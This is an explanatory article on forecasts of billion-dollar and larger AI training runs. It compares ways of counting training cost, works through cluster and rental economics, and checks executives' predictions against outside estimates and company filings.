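# Forecasts of billion-dollar to hundred-billion-dollar AI training runs and how they have fared

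## What a training run is and how its cost is counted

A training run is the period of computing in which a developer makes an AI model. Thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the billions of numbers inside the model (its parameters) until the output is good enough to use. According to estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, charted by Dror Poleg, the most expensive run cost under $1 million a decade ago and costs hundreds of millions today, roughly ten times the 2023 record. Since about 2020, executives, analysts and forecasters have tried to predict when a single run would cost $1 billion, $10 billion or $100 billion. Some of those dates have passed, but the forecasts are hard to check, mostly because people use "training cost" for several different sums.

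### From raw text to a finished model

Most large language models start with pre-training. The developer feeds in an enormous body of text, cut into short fragments called tokens, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch, the training software adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that would have improved its predictions. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. Post-training then turns this predictor into something people can use. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, such as a maths problem or a piece of code. A checker scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely.

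Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the institute fills its database, gives a rule of thumb for language models: six operations per parameter per token, for each pass through the data. Two of the six carry the token forward through the model, and the other four work out the corrections. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 1e26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. (Some models switch on only part of their parameters for each token, and then only the active part counts.)

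Developers had reason to expect bigger runs to produce better models because researchers had found scaling laws, regularities in which performance improves as parameters and training data grow. Our World in Data attributes a lot of the recent improvement in AI simply to scaling up existing systems. But better capabilities demand exponential increases in computing power, according to *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024).

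The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that chips get about 30% cheaper each year for a fixed level of performance. But it also reports that the computing used to train notable models doubles roughly every five months, which more than offsets the cheaper chips. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training costs have grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. Developers who want to build a better model need to know how much money to raise, and others want to know how many organisations will still be able to afford one.

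### Four sums with one name

Amortised cost is usually the smallest of the four. A developer who buys chips still owns them when the run ends, so the amortised cost includes only the value the hardware lost during the run, plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues, who prefer this method, assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year as better chips come out. They count the servers and the network as well as the chips, and the chips make up less than half of the total.

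One can also price the same run as if the developer had rented every chip from a cloud provider, by multiplying the number of chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) by the going rate. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) used this method, with estimates by Epoch AI. The method is simple but tends to overestimate the cost, because the leading developers mostly own their machines or have private deals with a cloud company. Cottier and colleagues' estimates were, on average, about twice as high using rental prices as using amortisation.

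Besides the final run, full development cost includes smaller test models, failed attempts, evaluation, and the pay of researchers and engineers. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run, with a median of 2.2. The evidence for that range is thin and comes from a handful of projects, including Meta's OPT-175B, whose developers put their total computing at roughly twice that of the largest run. Staff pay, including shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost for the four models the paper breaks down.

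The development cost of one model is only part of a company's R&D compute spending, which also pays for basic research and for models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, about a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. The total is therefore about ten times the cost of the final runs, compared with a multiplier of about two in the earlier paper. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the $5 billion covers everything the company tried that year, but experiments may also take a larger share than they used to.

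Cluster capital cost is the up-front price of the whole computing site, which is also used for other runs and to serve paying customers for years. Cottier and colleagues found that buying the hardware costs ten to a hundred times as much as the amortised cost of using it for one run.

### What GPT-4 cost

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and estimates of all four sums exist for it.

| Sum | GPT-4 | Whose estimate | What it leaves out |
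|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost of the final run | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues | Experiments, staff, buildings, training data |
| Final run at cloud rental prices | $78 million | Stanford HAI | Experiments, staff, training data |
| Full development cost | $90 million for hardware, plus energy and staff | Cottier and colleagues | Buildings, training data |
| Cluster capital cost | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues | Buildings |

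The best-known figure, Sam Altman's for GPT-4, cannot be placed in any of these rows with certainty. TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* reports that when he was asked at an MIT event whether training the model had cost $100 million, he said it had cost more and did not elaborate. Fortune (2024) later wrote that he had "vaguely pegged" the cost, which seems fair. The Stanford HAI survey prints his figure and its own $78 million on the same page without discussing the gap there.

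Altman may have meant the full development cost. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of that cost in the four models that Cottier and colleagues broke down, so their $90 million for GPT-4's hardware implies a total of roughly $140 million to $190 million, which fits his "more than" $100 million. But he could equally have meant the final run alone, because the estimates are uncertain. For models that ran on GPUs (the general type of chip that Nvidia sells), the paper gives its amortised figures a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the stated value, which is $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4.

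Even this range may be too narrow. Epoch AI grades its estimate of the computing used to train GPT-4 as "Speculative", the lowest of its three grades, because it rests on secondhand reporting about the chips and the length of the run. Altman's remark is therefore weak evidence of which method comes closest. Only the cluster price can be ruled out, because even half of $800 million, the bottom of the paper's range for GPU purchases, is far above any plausible figure for the run itself.

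### Turning FLOP into dollars

Many forecasts give the size of a future run in FLOP, and someone then has to convert it into money. The usual conversion, which Denain and Wu set out, gives a rental cost:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak FLOP per second is the chip's theoretical top speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips lose time waiting for memory and for each other, and Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% typical of large runs. The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

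Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 9.89e14 FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation, it performs about 1.25e18 FLOP in an hour. A training run of 1e26 FLOP would therefore need about 80 million chip-hours, or a little over 33,000 chips running for 100 days. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the run would cost $200 million. At the same rate, $1 billion buys about 5e26 FLOP.

The $2.50 hourly rate is an assumption, and it was slightly low by late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for actual deals in mid-October and $3.53 for advertised offers, which would put the example at $220 million or $283 million. The price was $2.95 by 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Epoch AI had used a general rate of about $2 in its estimates of OpenAI's spending in 2024. The rent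 on a four-year-old chip therefore seems to have risen, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such hardware loses 28% of its value every year. Nvidia's newer B200 rented for $9.52 an hour on 28 November, so a count of chip-hours is of little use for estimating cost unless the type of chip is known.

Utilisation can matter more than price. Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently because much of the work consists of generating attempts. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for it in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, which suggests how little outsiders know about it. At 10%, the same 1e26 FLOP would cost $700 million instead of $200 million. A forecaster could predict a future run's FLOP exactly and still misjudge its cost by a factor of three because the developer had moved computing from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

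When the hardware is easier to observe than the model, analysts can estimate a run's cost without a FLOP count. For GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price per chip. It had better evidence about the cluster, including satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, than about the amount of computation used to train the model.

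### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast of training cost can be scored only if it specifies which cost it means and whether its date refers to the start of the run, the end of it or the model's release. Suppose someone had predicted in 2021 that a training run would cost $100 million by the end of 2022. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and was released seven months later. The prediction was right if it meant full development cost and the end of training. It was wrong if it meant amortised cost, at least on the central estimate, and $100 million was far too low if it meant the price of the cluster. If the date referred to the model's release, GPT-4 came too late to count.

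Checking a forecast also requires someone to establish what the run cost. The developers know, but they publish less than they used to. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models, which outsiders need to estimate the cost. Stock market filings are firmer evidence, but they don't give the cost of each run. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in January 2026, they disclosed their total spending on R&D compute, and Denain and Wu still had to estimate the cost of individual runs.

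The remaining evidence is remarks by executives, who seldom explain which sum they mean, and estimates by outsiders, which are too imprecise to settle close cases. If the error range for GPU-trained models still holds, an amortised estimate of $500 million means the true cost could be anywhere from $150 million to $2 billion. A forecast of the first billion-dollar run could stay undecided well after its date has passed if it has to be checked against such estimates.

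## The price of a cluster and the price of a run

An analyst who knows what a cluster cost can work out roughly what a run on it costs. The first step is to spread the purchase price over the years the owner expects to use the site. Adding a year's running costs gives the price of having the whole site for a year. The analyst then multiplies by the fraction of a year that the run lasts, and by the share of the site that it occupies:

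cost of run = (purchase price ÷ years of use + yearly running costs) × (days ÷ 365) × share of site

### A one-gigawatt site

Companies now describe their largest sites in gigawatts. One gigawatt would supply around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a May 2026 estimate by Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run.

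Over five years, the purchase price comes to $7.6 billion a year. Running costs bring that to $8.5 billion a year, or about $23 million a day. A 90-day run on the whole site therefore costs about $2.1 billion, one eighteenth of what the site cost to build, and the bill passes $1 billion after about 43 days. (For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues' estimates gave a ratio of twenty.)

The site is hypothetical, and Epoch AI assumes that a large American cloud company owns it, powers it entirely from the grid and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 servers. Those servers account for 60% of the total yearly cost, or about $5.1 billion. Electricity would cost about $0.6 billion a year, based on Epoch AI's assumptions of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and equipment running at 71% of full load on average. If the price of power doubled, a run would cost only about 7% more.

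Dividing $38 billion by five is crude, because it ignores the cost of borrowing and assumes that buildings wear out as fast as servers. It puts the annual cost at 20% of the price of everything, or $7.6 billion. Epoch AI's model uses 24% for servers and networking, which includes a return on the money invested, and 13% for the longer-lived buildings. The two errors in the simple method partly cancel, and Epoch AI's estimate is $8.5 billion a year.

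Larger runs need more sites. At these prices, a 90-day run costing $10 billion needs nearly 5 gigawatts of capacity, which would cost about $180 billion to build. A $100 billion run of the same length needs nearly 50 gigawatts, which would cost about $1.8 trillion to build, more than the trillion-dollar cluster that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described in 2024.

In a white paper, Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecast that the biggest training runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. They consider more than 50 gigawatts plausible for all AI computing in the United States by then. A $10 billion run fits within the forecast for the biggest runs. A $100 billion run would use close to the country's entire AI capacity for 90 days, unless it ran for much longer or each gigawatt of capacity became much more expensive.

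### How far the answer moves

The number of years matters a great deal, and accountants and investors disagree about it.

| Years of use | Cost per day | 90-day run on the whole site | Days to reach $1 billion | Gigawatts for a $10 billion run of 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $37 million | $3.3 billion | 27 | 3.0 |
| 4 | $28 million | $2.6 billion | 35 | 3.9 |
| 5 | $23 million | $2.1 billion | 43 | 4.8 |
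| 6 | $20 million | $1.8 billion | 50 | 5.6 |

The big cloud companies used to write off servers over three or four years and now do so over five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). In early 2025 Amazon cut the period for some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry thinks the periods are too long and that the industry will understate its costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Fortune (2026) reports a similar argument from another critic, Brightman, that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years, well before companies finish writing it off.

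Cooper does not think the estimates are unreasonable. The write-off period is supposed to reflect how long a company plans to keep its servers, so two companies can honestly choose different periods for the same machine. A company that replaces its servers after three years can also sell the old ones, and the three-year row of the table does not include that income. If the company recovered a third of the $38 billion, the yearly cost would fall from $13.6 billion to $9.3 billion, not far above the five-year figure.

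The rents that old chips still earn are probably the best outside evidence. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, argues that a chip that still rents at a good price is clearly still useful, though shortages and gluts can distort the price. The rise in H100 rents in autumn 2026 therefore supports the longer periods, at least while chips are scarce.

All of this assumes that a day on the cluster costs the same in its first year as in its last. Cottier and colleagues instead start from the hardware's value when the run begins. By their method, a run that starts two years after the chips became available has only about half the hardware cost of an identical run on new ones. An outsider estimating the cost of a run therefore also needs to know the cluster's age.

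Doubling the run from 90 to 180 days doubles its cost from $2.1 billion to $4.2 billion. Many runs already last more than 100 days, but Epoch AI expects the typical length to grow by only 10% to 20% a year, because developers want to finish one model and start on the next.

The share of the site that a single run uses is harder to observe from outside. Epoch AI's white paper estimates that the power used for AI is split roughly equally among training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). If a one-gigawatt site followed that split and used the training third for one model, a 90-day run would cost $0.7 billion, and a run would have to last almost 130 days to reach $1 billion. A run can also use more than one site, and Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses. An analyst who prices only the largest building could therefore underestimate the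 cost of such a run.

The $38 billion buys a gigawatt of power capacity for the computing equipment alone, whereas many descriptions of a site's power also count cooling and other overheads. Total facility power is typically about 1.3 times server power. In its 2025 announcement, Epoch AI estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but only about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. A site that draws one gigawatt in total would need about 56 days rather than 43 to run up a billion-dollar bill.

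Newer chips, by contrast, raise the cost. The manufacturer Foxconn expects sites with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, plus $1.3 billion a year for electricity, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. With the cost of a one-gigawatt site spread over five years, a 90-day run would cost at least $2.6 billion, although it would also perform more computation than a run on older chips.

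A developer that rents pays more than any of these figures. Nesov (2024), in *Musings on LLM Scale (Jul 2024)*, puts the price of an H100 at $40,000, including its share of the data centre, so $1 billion buys 25,000 of them. Renting that many for 80 days at $2 an hour each costs about $100 million, a tenth of the purchase price. Over 90 days the rent would be about one ninth, twice the one eighteenth that an owner pays on Epoch AI's figures. Cottier and colleagues also found that rental costs were twice amortised costs.

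### A remark that two outlets read differently

In November 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whether the expense of larger data centres might hold AI back. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei guessed that most frontier companies were operating at "roughly 1 billion scale", give or take a factor of three, for models already finished or in training. He expected the figure to reach a few billion dollars in 2025 and perhaps more than 10 billion in 2026. He thought companies would aim to build "hundred billion dollar clusters" by 2027.

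The trade publication DCD reported this as a forecast about data centres, and introduced the passage as a discussion of how large clusters were getting. Marketing AI Institute's *Inside Anthropic's AI Development* said that in 2026 it might take more than $10 billion "to train a single model". These are very different predictions. A $10 billion cluster has a capacity of about a quarter of a gigawatt, and a 90-day run on it costs some $550 million. A $10 billion run of the same length would need nearly 5 gigawatts.

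The transcript gives no unit for the 2026 figure. Amodei's sentence about models favours the Marketing AI Institute's version, as do his remarks elsewhere. In Amodei and Midha (2023), in *Improving AI*, he gave a similar series of figures explicitly as the cost of models, and at the Council on Foreign Relations he spoke of models that cost "$10 billion to train".

But the question was about data centres, and the last figure in the series is for clusters. The 2026 figure also fits poorly with the 2027 one if it is the cost of a run. A $10 billion run of 90 days would need a cluster worth about $180 billion, so the $100 billion clusters of 2027 would cost less than the one used in 2026. If Amodei was thinking in rental prices, the run would need a cluster worth a little over $90 billion, and the 2027 clusters would cost hardly any more.

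His starting point doesn't settle the question either. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the largest training systems of 2024, with 100,000 H100s, at $4 billion to $5 billion, which is above Amodei's range of about $0.3 billion to $3 billion. Ninety days on such a system at $2 per chip-hour would cost $430 million, which is within that range. But Amodei was describing most frontier companies, not just the biggest spender, and Nesov's billion-dollar cluster of 25,000 chips was about the size of Meta's new training clusters in mid-2024.

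So neither outlet had firm grounds for its wording. The transcript does support a forecast that spending would grow roughly tenfold between 2024 and 2026, whether Amodei meant the price of a cluster or the price of a run. He may well have been thinking in orders of magnitude without distinguishing the two. Only the 2027 figure clearly refers to clusters, specifically those that companies would want to build, though Amodei added that he thought it would all happen.

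Other reports are vaguer still. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, an article about the price of data centres, reports Amodei as saying that it may one day cost $100 billion "to build an AI model", which could mean the price of the cluster or the price of the training run.

### Which price to quote

The price of the cluster is worth quoting because somebody has to finance the whole site before training begins and bear the loss if the model disappoints. A developer cannot build just one eighteenth of a site and use it for three months. Cottier and colleagues therefore recommend the purchase price for questions about financial risk and who can afford to enter the field, and the amortised cost for the economics of training and using models over a longer period.

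Someone other than the developer can finance a cluster, however. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic. Others lent about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centres. Google and the chip supplier Broadcom promised to absorb part of the losses if the payments stopped.

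Anthropic leased the chips rather than buying them, but it had to commit to five years, about twenty times the length of a 90-day run. The capital cost still matters to a developer in this position because the lease payments continue whether or not it has another model to train.

The capital cost is a poor measure of a model's price, because a site has time for about twenty 90-day runs in those same five years before its owner writes it off. Charging all $38 billion to the first run would make the other nineteen almost free. In practice, much of the capacity goes to other work. In Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a speaker for Anthropic says the company uses its chips "fungibly", for developing models, for its own internal work and for serving customers. A company could therefore build a very expensive cluster mainly because it had a lot of customers.

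The cost of the run is therefore the right test for a forecast that names a training run, and the price of a cluster is at most a sign of what its owner could do. Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site, for example, to cost upwards of $100 billion when complete. At the rates above, a 90-day run on $100 billion worth of capacity would cost about $5.5 billion, and a run would have to last more than five months to cost $10 billion.

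A billion-dollar run is much easier to reach. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass one gigawatt of total power during 2026, and the owner of any of them could spend a billion dollars in about eight weeks by using the whole site to train one model.

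## Has any single run cost a billion dollars?

A developer with a one-gigawatt site could spend a billion dollars on one run in about 43 days, but it is much harder to show that anyone has. The evidence comes from outside estimates, remarks by people in the industry, and the financial accounts of companies that are public or plan to go public. On this evidence, at least one model has probably cost more than a billion dollars to develop. Whether any final training run alone has cost that much depends on the prices used, and the evidence doesn't identify one that certainly did.

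### The record in Epoch AI's database

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's model database to chart how the highest estimated training cost of any released model has risen over time. In July 2026 that record was about ten times the cost of GPT-4, or roughly $400 million using Cottier and colleagues' figure for GPT-4. These are amortised costs in 2023 dollars, and converting them to 2026 dollars would add perhaps a tenth.

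The central estimate of this run's cost is $400 million, but applying Cottier and colleagues' error range for models trained on GPUs gives a range of $120 million to $1.6 billion. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the run cost more than a billion dollars is about one in seven. At rental prices, the central estimate would be about $800 million, and the chance of exceeding a billion would be about two in five.

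The chart's record could be too low, because the chart omits any model for which Epoch AI has not published a cost estimate. Poleg does not name the models on the line, so readers cannot use it to look up Grok 4, Claude Mythos or GPT-6. The record could also be too high. The highest of many uncertain estimates is more likely than the rest to be an overestimate, because overestimating a model's cost helps to put it at the top.

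Estimating the cost of a run has also become harder. Watching the hardware, as Epoch AI did for GPT-4.5, works best when a developer trains in one known place. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built to divide its work among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at several cloud providers. Satellite images of one building help little if outsiders can't tell which chips a run used.

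GPT-4.5 probably cost well under a billion dollars to train. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost roughly $500 million for all released models, including GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 could have exceeded a billion dollars only if it alone cost more than twice that estimate.

### Patel's $3 billion to $5 billion

Jeetu Patel, president and chief product officer of the networking equipment maker Cisco, gave a much higher figure in August 2026, putting the cost of training a frontier model at $3 billion to $5 billion. According to *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, a short item on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), he added that a developer would need $20 billion to $30 billion in revenue to earn the money back, and that a newer model replaces each one within months. He probably said this on a podcast, because Bronsdon (2026) interviewed him that month in *Parenting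 Your AI Agents for Best Results*, an episode with a chapter on the economics of frontier training.

The figure was reported without a definition, so it could mean the cost of the final run, of all the computing that went into one model, or of that computing plus staff. Patel didn't name a model or company. Cisco is not a frontier developer, so he was presumably repeating something he had heard or giving his own estimate.

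Epoch AI, working from reports in The Information, puts Anthropic's gross margin for 2025 at 40%, meaning that 40 cents of each dollar of revenue remained after the cost of running the models for customers. At that margin, Patel's revenue figure of $20 billion to $30 billion would leave $8 billion to $12 billion, more than twice what the training supposedly cost. Either Patel assumed a much lower margin, or he expected the revenue to also cover other expenses, such as staff and failed experiments.

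Anthropic's accounts are a better test. The company spent $8.9 billion on all computing in the first half of 2026, so a final run costing $3 billion to $5 billion would have taken between a third and more than half of the total. That is hard to believe, because Anthropic was also serving customers, running experiments and training several models. But if Patel meant all the research computing between one flagship model and the next, his figure fits fairly well, since half of $8.9 billion is about $4.5 billion. Another developer may spend more than Anthropic, but Patel's remark is still better evidence of what it costs to develop a model than of what a single run costs.

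Dario Amodei's remark in 2024 about models on a billion-dollar scale is no easier to pin down.

### What the companies' accounts contain

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that figure for the six months to June, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Anthropic added its third-quarter results a week later. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, puts the third-quarter expense at $9.863 billion, more than in the first two quarters combined.

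These sums are close to rental prices. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, was surprised to find capital spending of only $482 million in the first half, so Anthropic must have rented nearly all of its computing power. The rental version of an outside estimate is therefore the right comparison for any figure calculated from the accounts.

Part of the jump in the third quarter came from higher prices. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point to $5 billion of short-term computing priced well above the rates in Anthropic's long-term contracts. They also describe a change that will make later figures harder to compare. Anthropic used to buy computing as a service and record the expense as the capacity became available. It now leases more of the equipment directly, and accountants treat such leases more like an investment,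 spreading the cost over time.

The larger difficulty is that the expense combines research with serving customers. Sacra warns that it includes more than the cost of answering customers' requests. The companies know how it divides. *OpenAI vs Anthropic*, an AI After Hours blog post that draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, says that each company calculates its profits with and without what they call "compute for research". Investors would like to know too, and 22V Research (2026) listed the progress of training and R&D costs among the things to look for in Anthropic's finances.

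Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. These figures are second-hand, from an audited statement that the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing, though some of that money may have paid for things other than computing. OpenAI also rents computing from other companies. A billion-dollar run would have been about 6% of the payments to Microsoft, so OpenAI could certainly have afforded one.

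SpaceX owns xAI, which trains its Grok models at sites called Colossus. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft of the prospectus gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for building the first two clusters at Colossus II. Epoch AI estimates $38 million per megawatt for a typical site, fourteen times as much. The SpaceX figure almost certainly leaves out the chips, which make up most of the price, so it cannot be used to work out what a Grok run cost.

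According to the same article, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. If Anthropic devoted all of that capacity to one model, the rent would reach a billion dollars in 24 days.

### How much R&D computing goes into final runs

To estimate the cost of a company's final training runs from its total R&D compute spending, we need to know what share those runs take. Denain and Wu estimated this share for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai and compared the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI. The disclosed totals covered the year to September 2025 for MiniMax and the year to June for Z.ai. Denain and Wu compared each total with the cost of the models the company released in a twelve-month period starting one quarter later, because a developer pays for most of the computing some months before releasing a model.

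To estimate what the models cost, Denain and Wu mostly took FLOP counts from Epoch AI's database and converted them into the cost of renting chips. They used the speed of the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They assumed 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training and for fine-tuning on examples, and less for reinforcement learning. They then ran 50,000 simulations with values drawn from these ranges. Within each simulation, all the models shared the same hourly price and utilisation rates, because Denain and Wu regard both as conditions of the market at the time. An error in either therefore affects all the models together and does not average out.

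| Company | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of all final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax's high share depends heavily on one product, the video generator Hailuo 02. MiniMax disclosed so little about it that Denain and Wu give a range of $5 million to $51 million for its training cost. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but this figure is too low because the total still includes any spending on Hailuo research. Z.ai's share is probably too high because its total covers only the computing services it bought from others and omits the work it does on its own hardware.

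Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. If the theory is even partly right, OpenAI's 9.6% is the best guide to the share at Anthropic, another frontier developer, though the figure is two years old and comes from a different company.

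### Applying the shares to Anthropic

If half of Anthropic's computing expense in the first half of 2026 went to R&D, that portion would be about $4.5 billion. Applying the three shares to it would give a total cost of between $0.4 billion and $1.0 billion for all of Anthropic's final runs in those six months.

Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic offer some support for the assumption of a half. They put its 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference, which makes the R&D share 60%. Epoch AI calls these estimates "somewhat speculative" because they come from press reports. The filing allows a check on the total but not on the split. Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on computing in the first nine months of 2025. Its fourth-quarter revenue and the ratio of revenue to computing cost that Tully gives imply about $3 billion more. The total of about $7.4 billion is within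 a tenth of Epoch AI's $6.8 billion.

The division has probably changed since. Epoch AI's inference figure assumes the 40% gross margin, or 60 cents of computing for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, Anthropic would have spent $9.8 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, more than its entire computing expense. Serving must have become much cheaper relative to revenue, but nobody outside the company knows by how much. The table shows what different serving costs would imply. The lower end of each range is based on OpenAI's share and the upper end on MiniMax's.

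| Share of computing that went to R&D | Serving cost per dollar of revenue, first half | All final runs, January to June | All final runs, January to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0.38 | $0.3–0.6 billion | $0.5–1.3 billion |
| 50% | $0.27 | $0.4–1.0 billion | $0.9–2.1 billion |
| 60% | $0.22 | $0.5–1.2 billion | $1.1–2.6 billion |

Each total has to cover several models. Sacra lists Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 among Anthropic's products, and Mythos 5.1 uses the same underlying model as Fable. There is little evidence on how unevenly developers divide their money among models, but Denain and Wu estimate that Hailuo 02 took about 40% of MiniMax's training compute for 2025. If Anthropic's biggest run took 40% of the nine-month total in the middle row, it cost between $0.4 billion and $0.9 billion.

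To cost a billion dollars, that run would have needed about 11% of nine months of R&D compute, slightly more than OpenAI spent on all its final runs in 2024. That isn't impossible, since a company confident in its recipe might well put more of its computing into one large model. The third-quarter figures make it less likely if Anthropic bought the expensive short-term computing mainly to keep up with its customers, because less than half of the expense would then have gone to R&D.

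The same arithmetic gives a similar answer for OpenAI. If all its payments to Microsoft in 2025 were for computing, and half of that was for R&D, a 9.6% share for final runs comes to about $0.8 billion for the year.

None of these ranges gives a firm upper limit, because the shares come from other companies and earlier years. The only firm upper limit in Anthropic's accounts is the total expense, which is far too high to rule out a billion-dollar run.

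### The answer for each meaning of cost

Cluster capital cost passed a billion dollars years ago, and the largest training systems of 2024 already cost several times that.

Annual spending on R&D compute is also well over $1 billion at OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures are an estimated $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024 and $4.1 billion for Anthropic in 2025. Both would still exceed $1 billion if they turned out to be four times too high.

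The full development cost of one model has very likely passed $1 billion. Multiplying the $400 million record by 2.2, Cottier and colleagues' median multiplier for experiments, gives about $0.9 billion. Adding staff costs in the proportions they found raises the total to between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion. If experiments now make up a larger share of the work, the true figure is higher, and Patel's $3 billion to $5 billion would be less surprising.

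The evidence is close to evenly balanced on whether any final run has cost $1 billion at rental prices. Doubling the record gives $800 million, and Anthropic's largest run may have cost up to about $0.9 billion, based on its accounts and the middle assumptions. Several companies were training at this scale in 2026, and only one had to exceed the central estimate modestly to pass $1 billion. It is somewhat more likely than not that at least one run had done so by December 2026, but the evidence is not good enough to make that claim about any particular model.

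Probably no single run has yet cost a billion dollars on an amortised basis. For that to have happened, the most expensive run would have to have cost two and a half times the central estimate. Even the highest figure in the table for Anthropic, $2.6 billion, would imply that its largest run cost about $1 billion at rental prices, or roughly $0.5 billion amortised. Google and xAI could have trained something more expensive on their own hardware, and Anthropic's accounts are not evidence either way.

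## What AI executives predicted

In September 2023 Dario Amodei expected several developers to have billion-dollar models within a year or so. As of the end of 2026, nobody outside the companies can show that any single training run has cost that much. Amodei gave dated figures on at least four occasions between September 2023 and November 2024, so his forecasts are unusually easy to check. His figures match the price of clusters well but the cost of single runs badly, though he probably wasn't talking about clusters most of the time.

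### Fourteen months of figures

In the summer of 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei about security in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. Amodei answered that the industry was heading for networks of data centres that "cost as much as aircraft carriers", but he gave no dates. The newest American carrier cost about $13 billion, so a one-gigawatt site now costs as much as two or three of them.

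By September he was attaching years to his forecasts. In his conversation with Amodei and Midha, hosted by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he said the most expensive models of the day cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two. He thought several developers would probably have models "on the order of $1B" in 2024, and he expected "several billion, perhaps even $10B" in 2025.

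He was slightly more cautious in an April 2024 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars*. He still put the cost of current models at about $100 million, now with an error factor of "two or three". He said models then in training, due for release later that year or early in 2025, were "closer in cost to $1 billion". He expected the figure to move "more towards $5 or $10 billion" in 2025 and 2026.

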